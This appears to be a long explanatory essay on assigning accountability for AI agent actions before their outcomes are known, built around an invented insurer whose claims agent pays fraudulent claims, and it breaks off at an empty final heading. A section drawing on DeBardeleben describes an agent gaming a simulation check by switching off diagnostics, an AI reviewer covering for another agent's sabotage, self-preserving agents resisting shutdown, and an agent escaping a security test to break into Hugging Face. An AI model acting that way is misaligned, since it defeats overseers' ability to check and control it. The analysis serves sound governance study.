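# Assigning accountability for autonomous AI actions before their outcomes are known

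## What it means to answer for an AI action before its result is known

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems by itself, such as by sending payments, editing files or placing orders. Many of these actions are autonomous, meaning that they take effect without a person approving that particular action. If one causes harm, an institution can investigate who was at fault. It can also prepare before any harm occurs by naming the person who will answer for the agent, keeping records of how people controlled it, and giving somebody else the power to check.

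Accountability is an old subject in government, law and management, but writers rarely agree on what it means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Stephen Cranefield and Nir Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. An invented case helps distinguish the main terms.

Suppose a home insurer lets an AI agent settle claims of up to £5,000 without approval. The agent decides 2,000 claims a day, and one Friday it pays 40 fraudulent ones averaging £3,000, a total of £120,000. The insurer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the insurer is also the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

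### One payment, four moments

One payment on that invented Friday was £3,000 for water damage that never happened. Months earlier, the insurer's board had approved the £5,000 limit and made the head of claims answerable for the agent. The board put this into a mandate, a written statement of what the agent may do, under which conditions, and who answers for it. Although there was no claim or loss yet, the head of claims now had prospective responsibility, meaning a duty to guard against a kind of harm before any occurs.

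On Friday, the agent reads the claim, checks the policy, compares the photographs with typical repair costs and sends the money. No employee looks at the case, and the payment looks like any honest one in the day's totals.

The result becomes known three weeks later, when an investigator notices the same photograph in several claims, but it might never have been discovered. Oleg Solozobov (2026) observes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, which grew out of work on fraud detection, that the truth about automated decisions of this sort can emerge days, weeks or months later, or not at all. Fraud is especially easy to miss because a fraudster who gets the money won't complain, while a policyholder whose honest claim the agent refuses probably will.

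Finally, the head of claims gives an account to the board's risk committee, explaining why the limit was £5,000, which fraud checks supported it, and what has changed since. The committee asks questions and can lower the limit or recommend a new head of claims.

The committee did not need to follow the usual order and wait for the investigator. It could have called the head of claims on the Friday evening and asked most of the same questions, because the conduct at issue (setting the limit, choosing the checks, letting the agent run) was already complete. In this sense, a person can answer for an AI action before anyone knows its result. This would be process accountability, which means judging how someone made a decision. Outcome accountability means judging how the decision turned out, so it has to wait for the result and lets hindsight and luck affect the judgment.

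### Accountability and its neighbours

The definition of accountability that best fits the invented case comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented case, the head of claims is the actor and the risk committee is the forum, though a regulator or a judge could also act as a forum and ask different questions. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, since without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

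Although Bovens, writing about European institutions, calls accountability retrospective by nature, his definition requires only that the conduct be in the past. He also allows that the prospect of a hearing changes behaviour beforehand, and he mentions ministers who must justify their positions to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a meeting in Brussels. He separates accountability from control, which includes orders, incentives and rules that direct conduct without anyone having to explain anything. The £5,000 limit is control in this sense, because it would bind the agent just as tightly if nobody ever had to defend it.

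Responsibility overlaps with accountability, but both prospective and retrospective responsibility can exist without it. Prospective responsibility is a duty to do something. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) gives the example of a judge who has a duty to instruct the jury but does not have to answer to any particular body for doing so merely because of that duty. Retrospective responsibility means being rightly called to answer, or blamed, for something that has happened. A programmer at the provider who knowingly skipped a test of the photograph check and has since left the industry could bear this responsibility even if no forum existed to hold them to account.

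Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be accountable without being responsible, and Theodore Lechterman (2021) sets out both positions in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. Several philosophers make responsibility a precondition, because it is unfair to demand an account of something from a person who was not responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, in a 1996 study of computing, held that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has caused. Nissenbaum's position is the workable one for an institution. The mandate requires the head of claims to appear before the committee, and the committee uses the hearing to find out whether any blame is due. It can therefore hold the hearing even over a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

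Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty. Kroll gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which went off course and destroyed itself in June 1996 after a software routine crashed 37 seconds into its flight. The direct loss was about $370 million, and the European Space Agency was plainly liable for it. Yet no individual or part of the development team was held directly responsible, because programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have caught the fault. The invented insurer could likewise write off its £120,000 without questioning anyone, or question the head of claims for an afternoon without that person owing any money.

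An explanation can be given without a forum to judge it. Even if the agent attached a paragraph of reasons to every payment and the insurer published them all, no one would have the standing to reject them as inadequate. Accountability also does not require a full explanation of the software. Kroll points out that nobody asks for an official's decision to be explained in terms of neurons; bureaucracies give selective reasons, suited to the people who need them.

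An audit examines records against a standard, and forums often use its findings. Auditors might confirm that every payment on the Friday stayed under £5,000 and file their report, but there is no accountability if nobody has to respond to it. Bovens notes that audit offices can often expose waste but not compel a remedy, and depend on a parliament to press the minister. A committee can also summon the head of claims without an audit.

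The agent itself might count as the actor. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Lechterman discusses, thought an artificial system could be accountable without being responsible, since people can modify or delete it. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give accounts to one another and to people, and sketch a fictional earthquake in which an operator questions a delivery robot about its route and then changes its rules. Such accounts could give the risk committee useful facts. Kroll, however, reserves answerability for moral agents, in which he includes organisations, and there is a strong practical reason to do so. An article on AIhub discusses an agent that deletes a live software system, and points out that a human defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Treating the deletion as the machine's own decision hides those choices.

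### Records kept for a purpose

A duty to answer is of little use if the actor cannot establish what happened, so Kroll ties answerability to records. The records must describe the system's behaviour faithfully and stay intact until someone reviews them. The overseer, and anyone who relies on the overseer, must be able to see that the records meet both requirements. Kroll adds that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or never act on them.

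He advises first deciding what oversight is necessary, then working out which records would make it possible. The invented insurer could store the amount and time of all 2,000 daily decisions and still be unable to tell the risk committee whether £5,000 was a sensible limit. To judge that, the committee needs the loss estimates the board saw when it set the limit, the fraud checks in force on the Friday, the version of the agent that was running, and the name of the person who could have stopped it.

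Solozobov makes a related distinction between compliance evidence, which shows that somebody followed a procedure, and governance evidence, which lets an outsider judge whether people adequately controlled the decision. The "Fraud check passed" note beside each of the 40 bad claims is compliance evidence, since it doesn't show whether the check could have caught a reused photograph. Governance evidence must also be recorded when the decision or action takes place, not reconstructed later. A tamper-evident log helps preserve this record by letting reviewers detect later changes.

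### Why waiting for the result has become harder

If an employee spent ten minutes on each claim, 2,000 claims would take 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. The insurer bought the agent to avoid that work. According to Solozobov, K. M. Driver's preprint *The Paradox of Governance Calibration at Machine Speed* (2026) claims that AI decisions increasingly occur outside the window in which people can reliably intervene. Assigning someone to watch the agent does not necessarily solve this problem, because people who watch reliable automation stop paying attention. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned.

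Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* calls the wider problem the "accountability lag", meaning the growing gap between how fast AI multiplies consequential actions and how fast institutions can govern them. Making an extra automated decision takes almost no effort, while explaining or correcting one takes somebody's attention. Organisations tend to respond by keeping a reviewer in name only. The essay's example is a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that pace, one person could nominally review the invented insurer's entire daily caseload in 40 minutes.

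The essay also proposes a measure called accountability elasticity, which is how far an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct errors grows as its operations grow. It gives no formula, but if elasticity has its usual meaning in economics, an insurer that went from 200 claims a day to 2,000 (up 900%) while its complaints staff went from four to five (up 25%) would have an elasticity of about 0.03. This figure needs care because a forum can sample cases or examine the limit itself without reopening every decision. The number of complaints staff is also a poor guide to whether anyone will find the 40 frauds, which generate no complaints.

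Agents' speed makes accountability difficult, and so does the number of steps they take to carry out one request. For example, "settle this claim" becomes a policy lookup, a query to an outside damage-estimation service, a comparison with past claims and a payment order. Solozobov argues that such systems may have no single decision point to trace, and that their records end up scattered among components, some of them run by other companies. He bases this on an analysis of how the systems are built, not on measurements. The Stanford essay adds that an agent can merge what were separate decision points into one continuous sequence, so that a person sees the result only after the chance to intervene has passed.

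Some results are also permanent. Ivey Business School's *In the AI Race the Best Brakes Win* (2026) lists coding agents that wiped entire databases among recent corporate failures. The fraudsters in the invented example may have emptied their accounts by the Saturday. In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Wolfgang Rohde (2026) observes that an investigation completed in 2027 cannot undo what happened in 2025, and concludes that accountability after the fact fails structurally once systems outrun their overseers. His paper is conceptual, and the conclusion goes further than the observation. A late investigation can still compensate victims and change the rules, but it cannot be the only check on the agent's next 40 payments.

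### The parts of an accountability architecture

An accountability architecture consists of the named duties, limits on action, records and reviewing bodies that an institution sets up before a system acts. Much of its design follows from Lechterman's two conditions for accountability. The parties must agree who owes an account to whom, for what and by what standard, and the party that owes the account must be able to give it. Bovens's definition adds a forum that can act on the account it receives.

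The assigned duties are the part of accountability that exists before the agent runs. At the invented insurer, the head of claims would answer to the risk committee for payments under £5,000, by a standard stated in advance. Managers already assign duties this way with the RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. As Cranefield and Oren describe it, several people may share the work, but only the person with "yes or no authority" over it is accountable. Governments have applied the same idea to agents. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026 and revised that May and June, makes meaningful human accountability one of its four dimensions, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

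Assigning duties also means planning what evidence to record at the time. Cranefield and Oren divide this work into three stages. Before a task, whoever expects to give an account can choose a way of doing the task that includes logging. During the task, they must decide what to store. Afterwards, the other side must decide whether and when to ask for the account. The invented insurer would have to record its reasons for the £5,000 limit on the day the board approved it, and the state of the fraud checks on the Friday.

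In Kroll's account, oversight with power means that a designated authority can review the evidence and impose consequences based on it. This can work even when nobody could have written the right rule in advance, because the overseer can judge case by case whether conduct was acceptable. The consequences need not be punishments. The hypothetical risk committee might order the insurer to reopen wrongly refused claims, require a new check on photographs, or suspend the agent until the head of claims has a better answer.

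## Why judge the decision to let it act, and not only the result

The risk committee at the invented insurer could question the head of claims on the Friday evening, three weeks before anyone discovers the fraud. Whether it should spend its time that way is less obvious, since most Fridays end without a loss and a hearing costs several people an afternoon. The argument for judging the decision as well as the result has four premises:

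1. Results depend partly on luck.
2. People who know a result misjudge how foreseeable it was.
3. Some results arrive late, and some never arrive.
4. People who expect to explain their reasoning decide differently.

If these premises are true, an institution that looks only at results will blame some careful people, excuse some careless ones and overlook failures that never surface. It will also miss a chance to improve decisions before they take effect. The evidence for the premises is uneven, and they don't imply that the institution should ignore results.

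### A careful insurer and a careless one

Two hypothetical insurers use the same agent with the same £5,000 limit. The careful insurer first tested the agent on several thousand old claims, including known frauds, and bought a check for reused photographs. The careless one copied the limit from a competitor and tested nothing. One day, a gang with a new way of altering photographs takes £120,000 from the careful insurer, while nobody happens to attack the careless one. Anyone who judged only by that day's losses would call the careful insurer's head of claims to a hearing, even though the careless insurer made the worse decision.

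Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel pointed out that we think people deserve blame only for what they control. Yet we blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than one who swerves onto an empty pavement, though the drivers differ only in whether someone was standing there. Nagel found both convictions hard to give up and did not claim to reconcile them.

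Williams was less inclined to treat luck's influence on our judgments as a mistake. He described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander will not feel, and we would think worse of the driver if he felt nothing.

The two examples suggest different responses from an institution. When the committee decides whether someone should stay in charge of the agent, it should treat the insurers like Nagel's two drivers and compare how they prepared. But the careful insurer is also in the lorry driver's position. Although it did nothing wrong, it still has to deal with the loss, and it would be odd for it to reply only that its testing was excellent.

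### What knowing the result does to a judge

A committee that meets after the investigator's report must work out what the head of claims could have foreseen months earlier. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) tested how well people do this. He gave 367 students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. Some students estimated how likely each outcome was. Others did the same after being told which outcome had happened, though what they were told was usually false.

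In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimated chance of a British victory rose from 34% to 57%.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 94 more to guess what uninformed students had said, a task close to the committee's. The average effect was still 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution than students who read of a Gurka victory did. Likewise, a reused photograph may look like an obvious warning only to people who have heard about the fraud.

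Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons pooled together. The bias may therefore be weak when people read about remote events that mean nothing to them.

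In legal disputes, American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand to decide whether someone was negligent. A party is at fault if it skipped a precaution whose cost (*B*) was less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*). Suppose the invented insurer could have bought a better photograph check for £12,000 a year. With £120,000 at stake, failing to buy it would be negligent if the yearly chance of such a loss was above 10%. The court should use the chance as it looked beforehand, but has to estimate it after the loss.

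Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a problem with the same threshold. A city could pay $100,000 a year for someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, which would prevent a flood costing $1 million. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. Another heard almost identical evidence at a trial, after the city had declined to hire the operator and a bakery had flooded. Only 24% of the planning group (6 of 25) thought the city should hire the operator, while 58% of the trial group (15 of 26) found the city liable. In a third group, the judge warned participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone, but about the same share, 56% (14 of 25), found the city liable.

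The experiment was small, and its participants decided alone, without the instructions on burden of proof that real jurors receive. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) argues that group deliberation, higher stakes and jurors' distrust of plaintiffs' motives may weaken or offset the bias in court. It also notes that researchers had not tested whether foresight or hindsight gives the more accurate estimate. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that people underestimate dangers they have not yet seen. This seems quite likely with a new AI agent, which has no history of losses to learn from. A committee that has the board's original estimate can at least compare it with later losses and ask whether any error in it was reasonable.

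A bad result can make a decision look worse even when everyone agrees on how likely that result was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that killed 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the last eight participants said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they showed the bias too.

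Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with simple bets, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had hidden information. Forty people rated a man's decision to take an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, on a scale from −30 to +30. They rated it 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

This effect has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. The effect may not extend to every kind of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems.

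Writing down a forecast beforehand may not prevent hindsight bias in the person who wrote it. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study of 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences. The scientists found their results about equally expected whether or not they had registered their plans in advance (a correlation of −0.01). The study looked at scientists' views of their own work, so it does not show whether a forecast helps an outside committee. Part of the committee's problem is a lack of information, and a forecast supplies some of it.

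All of these experiments assume that the judge eventually learns the result. The insurer may never learn of some frauds, and because fraudsters don't complain, the errors it does hear about are a skewed sample. If it judged its head of claims only on known errors, the easiest way for them to improve their score would be to make the agent approve claims more readily. Undetected fraud would then rise, but the record would look better because complaints would fall, and this would continue until someone examined the payments.

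### Whether having to explain changes the decision

The last premise is that expecting to explain a decision gives people a reason to prepare for it. A head of claims who expects to explain the £5,000 limit has a reason to look at past losses before setting it. If they expect to be judged only on the year's losses, they have a reason to want those losses low but may have no better idea of how to keep them low.

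Laboratory studies give some support to judging how a decision was made. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their methods searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgments. Someone is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that people think more flexibly when a defensible method will protect them from blame, whereas pressure to get the right answer raises stress without offering guidance.

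The comparison was not entirely fair. Patil and colleagues point out that participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel like valued contributors. In the outcome condition of the 1996 study, the researchers compared people's answers with a statistical model's predictions and paid bonuses, but held no interview. Some of the benefit of process accountability may have come from the respect an interview conveys.

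Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review found that the benefits depend heavily on the circumstances. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about their reasoning and whose views they don't know. People who already know what the audience wants to hear may simply say it, and those who have already committed themselves may spend their effort defending the decision. The invented risk committee should therefore tell the head of claims about the hearing before the board sets the limit, and keep its preferred figure to itself.

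Later experiments narrowed the claim. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) reported three studies in which people combined several cues into one judgment. Process accountability consistently gave better results on simple tasks, where people could weigh each cue separately. The advantage did not extend to more complex "configural" tasks, in which the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Patil and colleagues go further and read these studies as evidence that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks. Fraud detection is plausibly a configural task, since the meaning of a reused photograph depends on whether it comes with a landlord's third claim for the same ceiling or a stranger's first claim.

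Outcome accountability has other advantages. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had given them, and looked for something better. This would be useful in an organisation with bad rules. Process accountability may also have no effect, as Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) found in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

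This premise has the weakest support of the four. Having to explain decisions can improve them, but the effect depends heavily on the task and the audience, and these experiments did not involve managers deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent. The other three premises would justify examining the decision even if the prospect of a hearing never changed anyone's behaviour.

### The case for judging by results

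Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Product liability law applies a version of this rule to defective goods. Its main appeal is that the victim does not have to prove what happened inside the company.

Suppose the invented agent refuses an honest £4,000 claim for a damaged roof. The family can produce the policy, the photographs and the builder's bill, but it cannot tell whether the insurer tested the agent properly. If the insurer only had to pay when its process was poor, the family would bear the loss whenever a careful insurer's agent made a mistake. The insurer chose to use the agent, profits from it, and can spread the cost of errors over all its customers. These are good reasons to make it pay without any inquiry into its conduct.

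Strict liability also avoids the problem that Kamin and Rachlinski found, because a court that doesn't need to decide whether a precaution was reasonable doesn't need to judge how likely the harm had seemed beforehand. According to Peters, the law professors Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen recommended wider strict liability as a remedy for hindsight bias, together with more safety regulation in advance.

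The rule can also encourage companies to take care even if nobody inspects their precautions. Suppose the £12,000 photograph check would prevent a 15% yearly chance of a £120,000 loss to other people. A company that must pay for every such loss expects the check to save it £18,000 a year in payouts, so it has a reason to buy the check even if no court estimates the 15%. Luck also matters less here, because an agent that makes 2,000 decisions a day makes half a million in 250 working days, and much of the good and bad luck should average out over that many decisions.

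These are strong reasons to let victims recover money without proving fault, but they don't remove the need to examine decisions. Strict liability works only if someone discovers the harm, traces it to the company and makes a claim, and if the company can pay. It would also do little about the 40 fraudulent claims, because the insurer already bears the full £120,000 loss. Its board still needs to know whether the head of claims set a sensible limit.

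Process review can also turn into a routine. Patil and colleagues note that most laboratory participants had to think broadly because they did not know what their evaluators regarded as a good procedure. Employees in real organisations usually know. If the hypothetical committee always asks for a signed risk assessment and a test report, the head of claims can supply both without learning whether the agent catches fraud. People may even keep following a defective procedure because it is the easiest to defend.

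Judging the decision could benefit companies. Peters discusses a proposal to judge defendants by standards that existed before the accident, such as reliable industry customs. He expects insurers and manufacturers to welcome such reforms, and warns lawmakers against adopting them too quickly. If an industry's customary tests were weak, its companies could pass every process review while their customers bore the losses.

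Results are evidence about how well a decision was made, as Baron and Hershey accept. Their participants were wrong to let the result affect their judgment of the decision because they already had all the information that the decision-maker had. Someone who knows less can reasonably suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision, especially if the people involved have reasons to mislead.

Suppose that, of the two invented insurers, the careful one has a 1% chance of a large fraud on any day and the careless one has a 10% chance. If an outsider who cannot tell them apart learns that one of them had a large fraud on Friday, the probability that it is the careless insurer rises from 50% to 91%. If the outsider learns instead that it had no large fraud that day, the probability falls only to 48%. The outsider therefore has good reason to start an inquiry after a large fraud but almost no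 reason to relax after a quiet day. Over 250 days, the careless insurer would expect 25 large frauds and the careful one two or three, so an outsider could easily tell them apart by their totals, provided that somebody detected the frauds.

Once the committee can see the test results and the reasons for the limit, it learns much less from that Friday's losses. It makes sense for a bad result to trigger an inquiry that judges people on what they knew and did. The committee also needs to examine some decisions that seem to have turned out well, because otherwise it would miss the careless insurer nine days out of ten.

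### Who pays, and what stops the payment

Strict liability and process review both put pressure on people. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (August 2026), DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that this pressure never reaches the AI system that selects the action. An employee who considers a shortcut knows they could lose their job or reputation by taking it. An AI agent has neither to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

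His main example is an agent that must rescue a failed physics simulation on a large computer. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, either of which might hide a scientific problem. A scientist who did so knowingly would risk being disciplined. Engineers can retrain or shut down the agent afterwards, but it had no career to protect when it chose the shortcut. Predicting the consequences would not necessarily help, since an agent could foresee that the change would hide a problem and still make the change if it was rewarded for finishing.

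DeBardeleben therefore separates who pays after a failure from what blocks an action beforehand. Liability gives the organisation a reason to prevent harm, but something else has to stop the agent at the time. He proposes "engineered heterogeneity", meaning that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. For the invented insurer, a separate system with its own record of past photographs might review each payment before it goes out. A second copy of the same model could miss the same frauds. DeBardeleben cites simulated cases in which an AI reviewer declined to report an AI agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the task.

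DeBardeleben's paper is an argument and a design proposal, with no measurements. He concedes that most of the controls are ordinary reliability engineering, and that separate reviewers can fail together if they share a weakness or an attacker compromises both. He also considers whether future systems might care about penalties, but warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its faults or resist shutdown.

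He applies the argument to an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but before the agent took its first action, people at OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and chosen to rely on containment that later failed.

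The asymmetry also limits what a duty to explain can achieve. The prospect of a hearing might make the head of claims think harder about the £5,000 limit, but it cannot make the agent hesitate over a suspicious photograph on the Friday. Any caution at that moment has to come from how people built the agent and from the limits and checks they placed around it.

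## Who is responsible, and on what ground

Engineers at the provider trained the hypothetical claims agent, the insurer's board approved its £5,000 limit, the head of claims runs it, and a supervisor on the Friday shift could have switched it off. When the 40 fraudulent payments are discovered, each of them can point to something somebody else controlled. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in cases like this.

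### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the familiar idea that people are responsible only for what they control. In his account, control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who has control. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because the user had no reason to prepare for an explosion.

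His next premise was that this arrangement doesn't fit machines that learn while in use. He imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such mistakes are also unavoidable, because the system learns by trial and error.

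Matthias added that people often cannot supervise such machines, because the machines work too fast or supervision would cost too much. He concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up the machines.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But responsibility doesn't require complete control. A shop owner doesn't have complete control over a new employee, but can still be at fault for leaving the employee alone with the till on the first morning.

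It also matters whether the control is over individual errors or their overall amount. Matthias considered statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts will run close to their best performance, and dismissed them because they don't rule out a particular error. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument. Although the insurer's board could not have predicted the £3,000 payment for water damage that never happened, it could have estimated how much fraud the agent would let through in a year. It needed only that estimate to set a sensible limit.

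Peter Königs (2022) makes a similar objection in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders, and she is clearly responsible. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when people were neither careless nor malicious. Königs finds that believers in the gap haven't specified what conduct would then be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one.

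He also doubts that gaps would matter much if they existed. Marc Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right about what the term means, but his point doesn't help anyone identify an actual gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and for the rest blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk.

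Most of this dispute is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also weaken other kinds of responsibility, and they distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** AI makes a harm so hard to predict or prevent that everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who relies on an opaque system and cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
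- **Public accountability:** a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, often because discretion has moved from officials to software experts whose work is harder to scrutinise.
- **Active responsibility:** people who design or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable. They discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that we accept this if people took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but that for AI this is in dispute.

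An active responsibility gap is the one an institution can close before anything goes wrong. Even if the invented insurer assigned every duty sensibly, it might still find that nobody deserved blame after an attack by a gang using a new technique, but it would at least have had people trying to prevent the attack.

### Grounds that pick out different people

To assign a duty beforehand, the insurer needs a reason to choose one person over another. If that reason is control, the provider's engineers are responsible for how the agent reads photographs and the board is responsible for the size of the limit, although none of them chose any of the 40 payments.

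The person who knows of a danger may not be the person who controls the agent. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats control, causation and knowledge as separate conditions for responsibility, and a person can easily meet one without meeting the others. For example, a junior fraud analyst might have read about a gang that reused photographs but had no authority to change the agent's checks. Assigning duties only to people who already knew of a danger would also give managers a reason not to ask about dangers.

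The supervisor on the Friday shift could most directly have prevented the loss, by stopping every payment. But they had little reason to do so, because the 40 frauds made up 2% of that day's claims and looked like honest ones.

If responsibility is based on benefit, it falls on the insurer, which saves on wages, and on the provider, which collects a fee. Like strict liability, this ground helps to settle which company should pay. It doesn't identify which employee should test the photograph check, and the insurer's shareholders, who also benefit, can do very little about the check.

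Assigning responsibility by role makes the head of claims responsible, because that job already includes preventing wrongful payments. An institution can settle roles in advance and keep them filled when people leave. However, it can also give an impressive title to someone who has no control or information. The sensible course is to choose the responsible person by role and then give that person the control and information the role requires.

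### A duty that comes with the role

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026), a philosophical paper without measurements, gives the fullest argument for assigning responsibility by role. In its example, the head of a research group uses an AI agent to handle her correspondence, which runs to dozens of messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, there is a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. Approving every message would lose her the benefit of the agent, but she could tell it beforehand that supervising students matters and look through the week's refusals afterwards.

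Their argument has three premises. A role such as driver or surgeon brings a duty to guard against the harms that the activity can impose on others. The terms that a principal sets for an agent express what her role requires of her. And when the activity is using an agent, setting those terms, inspecting the results and revising the terms is all that guarding against harm consists in. It follows that a principal who does this properly is fulfilling her duty. (They call the terms a "normative agenda", which is close to a mandate; its contents are a matter for a later section.)

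The premise about roles works well for drivers and surgeons, whose duties are old and familiar. It is less secure for someone who oversees an AI claims agent, a job that hardly existed a few years ago. Baum and colleagues hold that role duties don't depend on a contract, so the insurer could not reduce the duty by writing a narrow job description. But without an established practice, people will disagree about what the job requires, and the insurer's opinion will often prevail. Some duties also don't depend on a role. For example, a cleaner who noticed the same flooded kitchen on three screens ought to mention it.

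The premise about terms fits a good mandate better than a typical one. The hypothetical careless insurer copied its £5,000 limit from a competitor, so the limit didn't reflect anyone's role. Baum and colleagues accept that a principal may have to work within policies she didn't write, which is normal in a large company.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing more is required, which is too strong. The head of claims could also hire investigators or ask the bank to hold payments for a day, and neither is a term set for the agent. Baum and colleagues defend the claim by counting the decision whether to use the agent as part of the practice, and by excluding duties that belong to other people. But if the practice expands to cover everything the head of claims ought to do, the claim becomes true by definition. An institution can rely on the weaker claim that setting and revising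 the terms is a large part of the duty, and the part that outsiders can most easily inspect.

The paper also covers only cases in which one person supervises one or more agents, not those in which several people share the oversight or the principal is an institution. The invented insurer is an institution, so it has to divide the duty among individuals before the argument applies to any of them.

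### Answering without being at fault

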